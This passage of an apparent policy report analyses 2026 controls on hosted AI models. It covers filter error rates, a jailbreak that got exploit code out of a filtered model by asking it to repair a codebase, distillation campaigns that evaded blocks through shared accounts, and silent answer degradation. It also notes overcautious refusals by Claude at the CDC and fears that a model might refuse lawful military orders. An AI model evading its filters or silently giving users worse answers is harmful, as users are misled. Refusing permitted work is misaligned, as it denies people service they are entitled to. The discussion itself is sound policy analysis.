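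A determined user can sometimes get past a filter with what is called a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The institute's result deserves more weight than the short testing time suggests, because criminals will have far more time. Anthropic considers it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

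Some of Fable 5's restrictions were harder to see. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted an Anthropic statement about safeguards against using the model to develop competing models. The safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective, for instance by modifying the prompt, without informing the user or switching to another model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions like these. The percentage is small, but the safeguards are a good example of the power that worried Shevlane's critics. A company can use its control of access to hold back rivals, and a customer who receives a worse answer has no reason to complain because nothing appears to be wrong.

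### What a 99 percent filter does

A larger safety margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter would miss 10 harmful requests and block about 1 million harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
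|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 990 | 999,990 |
| Let through | 10 | 98,999,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,999,000 |

The share of blocked requests that are really harmful is:

990 ÷ (990 + 999,990) ≈ 0.1 percent

For every harmful request it stops, the filter also blocks about a thousand harmless ones. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate blocks many harmless requests. Employees could not easily correct these mistakes by hand. Checking a million blocked requests at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight people working full time for a year.

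Suppose the engineers then tighten the filter to catch 999 of the 1,000 harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests it blocks rises to 5 percent. The filter now stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about four million more harmless ones, or more than 440,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. The 5 percent is an assumption, but tightening a given filter always involves some tradeoff of this kind. A better classifier can reduce both errors, as Anthropic's work on biology was meant to do, but developing one takes research and time.

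The ten requests that get through may also come from the people a provider most wants to stop, because they try again. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

In practice, attempts to get past a filter affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed, but a provider that notices a hundred suspicious requests from one account can reduce that chance by suspending the account. A filter that judges each request separately therefore needs logging, review and suspension to back it up.

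If a law required only near-perfect blocking, a provider could comply by refusing every question about biology. The regulator would also struggle to check compliance. To be 95 percent confident that a filter misses fewer than one harmful request in 100,000, testers would have to try about 300,000 harmful prompts without a single miss, and real attackers would still write prompts that nobody had tested. A more sensible law would limit both how many harmful requests a filter misses and how many harmless ones it flags, measured on an agreed set of tests, and set a deadline for repairing each reported bypass. A repair can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. The filter that Anthropic added in June to settle its dispute with the US government blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

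These figures count every wrongly blocked request equally, but a person who gets an answer from Opus 5 has lost less than a person who gets a refusal. That is a good reason to use a weaker model as a fallback, and a rule that counted only blocked requests would not reflect this difference in harm.

### Thirty days of records

Since the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required the company to keep prompts and answers from this class of model for 30 days on every platform that offers it. Consumer services already kept them, so the change affected businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic had stored nothing.

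Some misuse becomes visible only over many requests, so detecting it requires keeping records. A spying campaign, for example, may consist of hundreds of small programming tasks that each look normal. Anthropic said that no employee could read the records by default. A small number of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as after an automatic system had flagged a conversation, and a log that the reviewers could not alter would record every access. The company would delete the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty required it to keep the data longer.

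Many businesses refused to accept Anthropic's data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them because of privacy obligations. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software would still look for misuse over a period of time, but the records could be stored in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Alerts would go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee would need to review them.

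In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default, so the headline about dropping the requirement overstates the change. Eligible customers were exempt until the new system was ready, but they remained subject to the real-time filters and to enforcement, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption.

The compromise gives the customer some of the power to observe how the model is used. That makes sense when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to know and can act quickly. It makes less sense when the customer is misusing the model, since the alert goes to the culprit. Keeping records in a hundred separate cloud accounts could also make it harder to notice one campaign spread over many customers. A regulator who wants providers to monitor for misuse should therefore ask who receives the alerts and whether the provider can still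 suspend an account because of them.

### Accounts, people and resellers

An account check shows which account sent a request, but often reveals little about the person using it. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to block foreign nationals from its two new models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A rule meant to exclude some users can therefore end up excluding all of them. Mythos 5 largely avoids this problem because Anthropic vets a small number of organisations, but such vetting would be very hard to extend to the public.

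Businesses can use Fable 5 directly from Anthropic or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's policies for the model apply on all of these platforms, but retained records stay with Amazon when a business buys access through its Bedrock service, and with Google when it buys access through Google's platform. Some of these businesses build products on the model for their own customers, so the person who types a prompt may have no contract with Anthropic. Identifying that person may require two or three companies to cooperate.

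Some intermediaries exist to hide who is using a model. US agencies have described a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where American developers do not offer their services. The agencies also mention aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models and automatically obscure information about the user. A provider can close an account that belongs to such a service, but the people running the service can move to another account.

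### Distillation

These weaknesses matter most for distillation, which can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone copying its weights. Someone sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. If xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ the strong model's answer, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

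where p is the probability that the new model gives to that answer. The sum falls as the new model becomes more likely to answer as the strong one did. The result is an imitation rather than a copy, and its quality depends on the model that the imitator started with and on which questions the imitator asked.

Shevlane recognised this threat in 2022 and suggested quotas on the number of queries. Quotas are weak because a distiller can split its queries among many accounts for little money. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output at launch, so a billion tokens of answers cost $50,000, plus a smaller amount for the prompts. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model from scratch. Spread over 1,000 accounts, it is $50 of answers each, which would not look unusual for a professional programmer. A distiller still has to pay for some training, but can save on the expensive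 work of producing good examples.

By 2024, Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the legal journal Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made more detailed accusations against Chinese companies in early 2026. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could also strip away a model's guardrails, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

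On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies considered distillation the core of the companies' strategy and alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3.

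Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It dates DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but the public could use Fable 5 only for about three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Less than three weeks of access is enough to collect data for a last round of fine-tuning but hardly enough to account for most of the model's abilities.

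China rejected the accusations the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said they had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies' own reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. It objected to the "broad geographic restrictions" in American user agreements and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry had attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and that four of the accused companies had not immediately responded. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the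 Commerce Ministry had also denied that Chinese companies distilled American models but described the practice as widespread in both countries.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the advisory calls it legitimate and useful. The ministry's comparison with American companies is weaker. A developer that distils a Chinese model with published weights is using something its owner made public, whereas the advisory alleges that Chinese companies used proxies to get around a refusal. The accusation of "malicious" distillation does not settle whether they broke any law, as opposed to a company's terms of use.

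The agencies advised American developers to watch for unusual accounts and to share information with each other, since a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each of them. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. In *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, Hsiao (2026) considered this the most striking proposal because the provider would not tell the user. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguard against distillation informs the user and switches to a weaker model.

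Secrecy helps here because a distiller who is openly refused will know to try another route. But it also makes mistakes much worse. A legitimate customer who sends many similar prompts, such as a company testing its own product, could receive slightly wrong answers for months and build on them. According to Hsiao, the agencies meant the method for requests that a provider is highly confident are malicious. A provider that adopts the method should at least have to record each use and let an independent auditor check how often it was applied by mistake.

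Controls on hosted access cannot undo a distillation that has already succeeded. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so even if Anthropic found and closed every account that supplied the data, Kimi K3 would keep whatever it had learned from Fable 5.

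## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government took a commercial AI model offline worldwide in one evening by sending its developer a letter. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company said that Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and had its approval to deploy (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and the government heard about it.

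At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

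| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| From 1 July | The public | The approved US organisations, with more partners to follow |

The partial return began on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a second letter. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30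 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove describes this as a return to the earlier status quo, which is true of Fable 5 but not quite of Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

In the June 12 letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he gave no details of the jailbreak. David Sacks, a former White House AI chief, gave a fuller version of the government's case (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A senior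 official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic thought the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities. By 30 June, Anthropic had reviewed Amazon's report in full and added that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

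These tests are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because someone could have tried it on harder targets, where Fable 5 can do things that Haiku 4.5 cannot. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. The government never published an assessment that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's account. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter on 14 June, arguing that the order could help American adversaries more than it hurt them. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) put the number of signatories at over 100.

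### "Is informed" letters and deemed exports

An "is informed" letter lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement without changing its public list of controlled items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement applies immediately. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft rule and invite comments. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that it also doesn't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, S&P Global (2026) reported.

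The June 2026 letter was the first of its kind to cover every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The first lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. That power is a poor match for an order that also shut out Canadians and Japanese. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act requires an interagency and public notice process before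 the government identifies a technology as emerging. In a letter that Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published on 18 June, a bipartisan group of House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process.

Both powers also apply only when there is an export or a transfer. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

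Suppose a Canadian engineer works in California for the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from earlier, and that Alder is a controlled technology. If the developer lets the engineer copy Alder's weights, that is probably a release and therefore a deemed export to Canada. If the same engineer goes home and asks Alder's public app for a recipe, the engineer receives only a recipe. Lutnick's order treated both events as exports, and for nearly all of Anthropic's customers only the second kind mattered.

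### The argument that access is not an export

The Harvard Law Review argues that answering a prompt does not release the model. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that a release must reveal the technology, so potential access is not enough, and even seeing an item briefly may not count. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

The bureau had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them widely, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked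 this power. The opinions are better evidence of that than the bill, since one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

Harvard Law Review also compares access to a model with access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the original source code from it. The export rules still exclude object code from deemed exports, so giving someone access to it does not count as a release just because they could laboriously extract the source code.

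The essay is less convincing when it suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for widely disseminated software. If Fable 5's users never receive the model, Anthropic has not disseminated it to them. A developer that had published its model's weights would have a much better claim to that exception.

### The best case for Commerce

Commerce could answer the object-code comparison by arguing that distillation lets a foreign company get some of what the export rules are meant to protect. That would be a good argument for limiting bulk use, but it would not explain why an individual user abroad, such as a nurse in Toronto, needed a licence to ask one question.

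In a stronger theory, Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, certain outputs, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best. But they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on the weights would have affected only the company's foreign employees, possibly including those needed to repair the filters.

An argument based on the models' outputs is more promising for the government. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. So if Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone abroad, that code might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* had also argued that debates about chips and weights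 were obscuring the problem of outputs.

To justify a ban on all foreign access because of dangerous outputs, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those outputs. Rozenshtein recognises that the two sides disagreed on this question of fact. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without mentioning outputs or identifying the controlled items they might help to build. It also objects that an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access.

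The outputs theory is still Commerce's best, because it concerns something sensitive that actually crosses a border. It could support a licence requirement for exploit code, or a short suspension while a serious flaw in the filters remained unfixed. An indefinite worldwide ban would need much better evidence than the government disclosed.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which the bureau would identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its list. Every developer would then know where the threshold lay, although the bureau would still have to show that remote use was an export.

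### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in Washington, claiming a contractual right to use the model and arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, according to The Next Web (2026), planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it.

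Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms, so no judge ruled on whether access is an export. A temporary order like this one is hard to test in court. Eighteen days is a long time for a company to go without a working product, but lawsuits usually take much longer, and the government can end the customer's main grievance by lifting the order. The government could still use the same legal theory in another letter. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the government before a release.

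### The fix was a new filter

Lutnick's order required a licence for two named models, but it changed only who could use them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the weights never left US territory and that access to the model's capability is what crosses borders. The fix also kept the model in place. Anthropic only added the filter mentioned earlier, which stops the reported technique in nearly every case but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Mayer Brown had suggested that the government might be worried about offensive outputs rather than models in general, and the filter fits that narrower reading much better than the order's wording does.

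Requests that the new filter blocks still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, a blocked user may still get much the same help with the examples that alarmed the government. The filter is useful only if the technique would have let people get more from Fable 5 on harder problems, which neither side has publicly shown.

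It isn't clear what persuaded officials to lift the controls. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. Kessler had told House members that the same centre assessed the risks of models for the department. If its researchers thought even the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency ban was weaker than officials suggested. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, given after the company had reached a settlement.

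The government got more than a filter. Lutnick's final letter, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes it, listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to provide computing power for government testing. The detailed terms of the commitments in Lutnick's letter are not public. Spencer Fane quotes Lutnick's warning that Commerce could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The government thus gained some influence over products that did not yet exist, although its original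 complaint was about one weakness in one product.

### Speed, precision and fairness

One letter to one company took a model offline worldwide within hours. The order worked so fast because Anthropic held the only copies that mattered and could switch them off centrally. Anthropic also had a lot to lose by refusing, since it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing and the letter threatened prosecution.

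The order was much less precise. Lutnick wanted to exclude foreigners, but Americans lost access too. The worry was a weakness in Fable 5's filters, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders. They already had permission to use it without the cybersecurity filters, so a jailbreak gave them nothing new. When access began to return, the government allowed the less restricted version first because it knew who would be using it. Nothing changed for the other models that could reproduce Amazon's results.

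Customers could be affected without knowing they used either model. A sales tool or coding program might call Fable 5 in the background, perhaps because it automatically adopted Anthropic's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace such connections and find out which of their foreign employees could reach the models indirectly. A regulator that restricts access by nationality asks every business in the supply chain to know its users' nationalities.

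The effect on AI companies' own staff could also be severe, though some critics overstate it. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. But many people born abroad are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The share affected must therefore be smaller, though the figure they cite can't show by how much.

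Whether the government treated Anthropic fairly is harder to judge. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities. But on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Officials also say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. None of this establishes a motive, and without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a well-founded order from a vindictive one.

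Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but it wants a process set out in law, with clear technical standards. Five senators asked for something similar in a 3 August letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked how a company could see and rebut the evidence against it, how long decisions would take, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.

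Anthropic has proposed an answer to the last of these questions and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scores would still leave room for argument. Anthropic says the technique Amazon found added no capability, but it amounts to asking for software repairs, which sounds easy to use and easy to discover. Somebody would have to decide how much each score counts, and the companies whose models are affected shouldn't decide alone.

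Some emergencies require action before a full hearing can be held, so a fairer law could still let officials suspend a model immediately, provided they gave the developer their evidence within a day or two and justified the suspension to a judge within a couple of weeks. The developer could then respond to the evidence, and customers would know when to expect a decision.

Relations improved without any such law. In September, Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had done what the government asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

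### Copies that a letter cannot switch off

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that businesses can download and run on their own machines. The release was probably well under way before the American order, because models take a long time to train, though Graylin and Rosenwasser see it as a response to the order and Z.ai could use the order in its marketing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were released in July, was within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures.

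A US order could not have taken Z.ai's or Moonshot's open-weight models offline as it did Fable 5, even if both companies had been American and eager to comply. They could have closed their own hosted services, but people who had already downloaded the weights could have kept running the models. A new filter would have protected only the services that chose to install it. Regulators can therefore learn a good deal from the June order about hosted models, but almost nothing about how to deal with a dangerous flaw in a model whose weights have been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help with such models, but only at the right chokepoints.

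A copy held by a known customer falls between these cases. The government would have needed a second order, addressed to the insurer, to stop the insurer's copy of Alder.

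## When the customer runs the model: the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

The US military's use of Claude resembled the insurer's use of Alder. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used models named Claude Gov through contractors' and cloud companies' platforms. Anthropic supplied the models but did not run them. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and two courts had to consider what a developer still controls after a customer has its model.

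### What travels with the copy

When a customer runs a model, the refusals trained into its weights remain, but most of the developer's other safeguards are lost or pass to the customer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the Pentagon's arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude with training, a usage policy, and software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

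| Part of the arrangement | Where it was | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour, including refusals | In the weights, on the customer's side | Change it only in a new version |
| Prompts and risk scores | On the customer's side | Nothing, because it could not see them |
| Usage policy | In agreements with the companies whose platforms the Pentagon used | Object, renegotiate or stop supplying models |
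| New versions | With Anthropic until the Pentagon approved one | Train and offer them |
| Off switch | With whoever ran the machines | Nothing |

An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic couldn't send out a patch as a software company might. Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it. The Pentagon could therefore refuse any update, but would then be left with an ageing model.

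Trained refusals are the only safeguard that keeps working inside a closed network without anyone's cooperation, but they can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial Claude it was using refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If the refusals had come from the weights of a copy on a closed network, the agency might have had to wait for a new version.

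The "customer" in such an arrangement is often several organisations. The insurer has Alder's file and can retrain it, but a soldier who uses Claude through a contractor's platform may be unable to copy or retrain the model, even though it runs on a military network.

### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, while the two sides were discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including highly sensitive operations, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions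 on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic limited Claude's use in weapons because it considered Claude not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law would not have resolved the first surveillance concern, because Anthropic thought the law allowed too much.

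Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" when he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from military systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which he might instead force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

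Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

### The alleged veto

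The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

He had two main pieces of evidence. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. And after the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) names the contractor as Palantir, citing press reports in the court record. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before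 the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Anthropic replied, in a filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic*, that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch". The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael had warned in his declaration of 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but in his next one, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

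Calling this a "veto" confused a legal power with a technical one. Anthropic wanted a contract under which certain uses would be a breach, and the proposed telephone call would have given it a real say in whether to allow an exception. But if an officer had gone ahead without calling, Claude would have kept running. Anthropic had technical power over the models it hosted. In June it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of receiving a government letter, but it could not have done the same to the Pentagon's copy of Claude.

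Trained refusals give the government a better argument. A model might refuse an order in the field because of how its developer trained it a year earlier, even if nobody at the company knows about the operation. Signing the Pentagon's clause would not have removed that possibility, because the model's weights would have stayed the same.

### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had used two statutes, and all challenges under the second go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one on 25 September.

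| | Lin's case | D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a law on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system | A list that also includes "manipulate" |
| Does the risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
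| Result | Lin set the label aside | The label stands |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about hacks and other covert acts. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, and she saw no reasoned basis for inferring a threat of sabotage from Anthropic's stubbornness.

According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit's majority, accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude "with noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". His ruling therefore did not require any suspicion of sabotage. He said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Courts can therefore reach different results on the two labels, even though both concern the same company and model.

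Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and covered only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

This is a serious objection because every AI developer shapes its model's behaviour through training. If doing so openly counts as manipulation, the definition could cover the whole industry, and the Pentagon would have wide discretion over which companies to treat as risks.

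The majority's concern about reliability is still reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Such a failure does the same damage whether or not the developer meant well. Thayer, who had filed a brief on the government's side, similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

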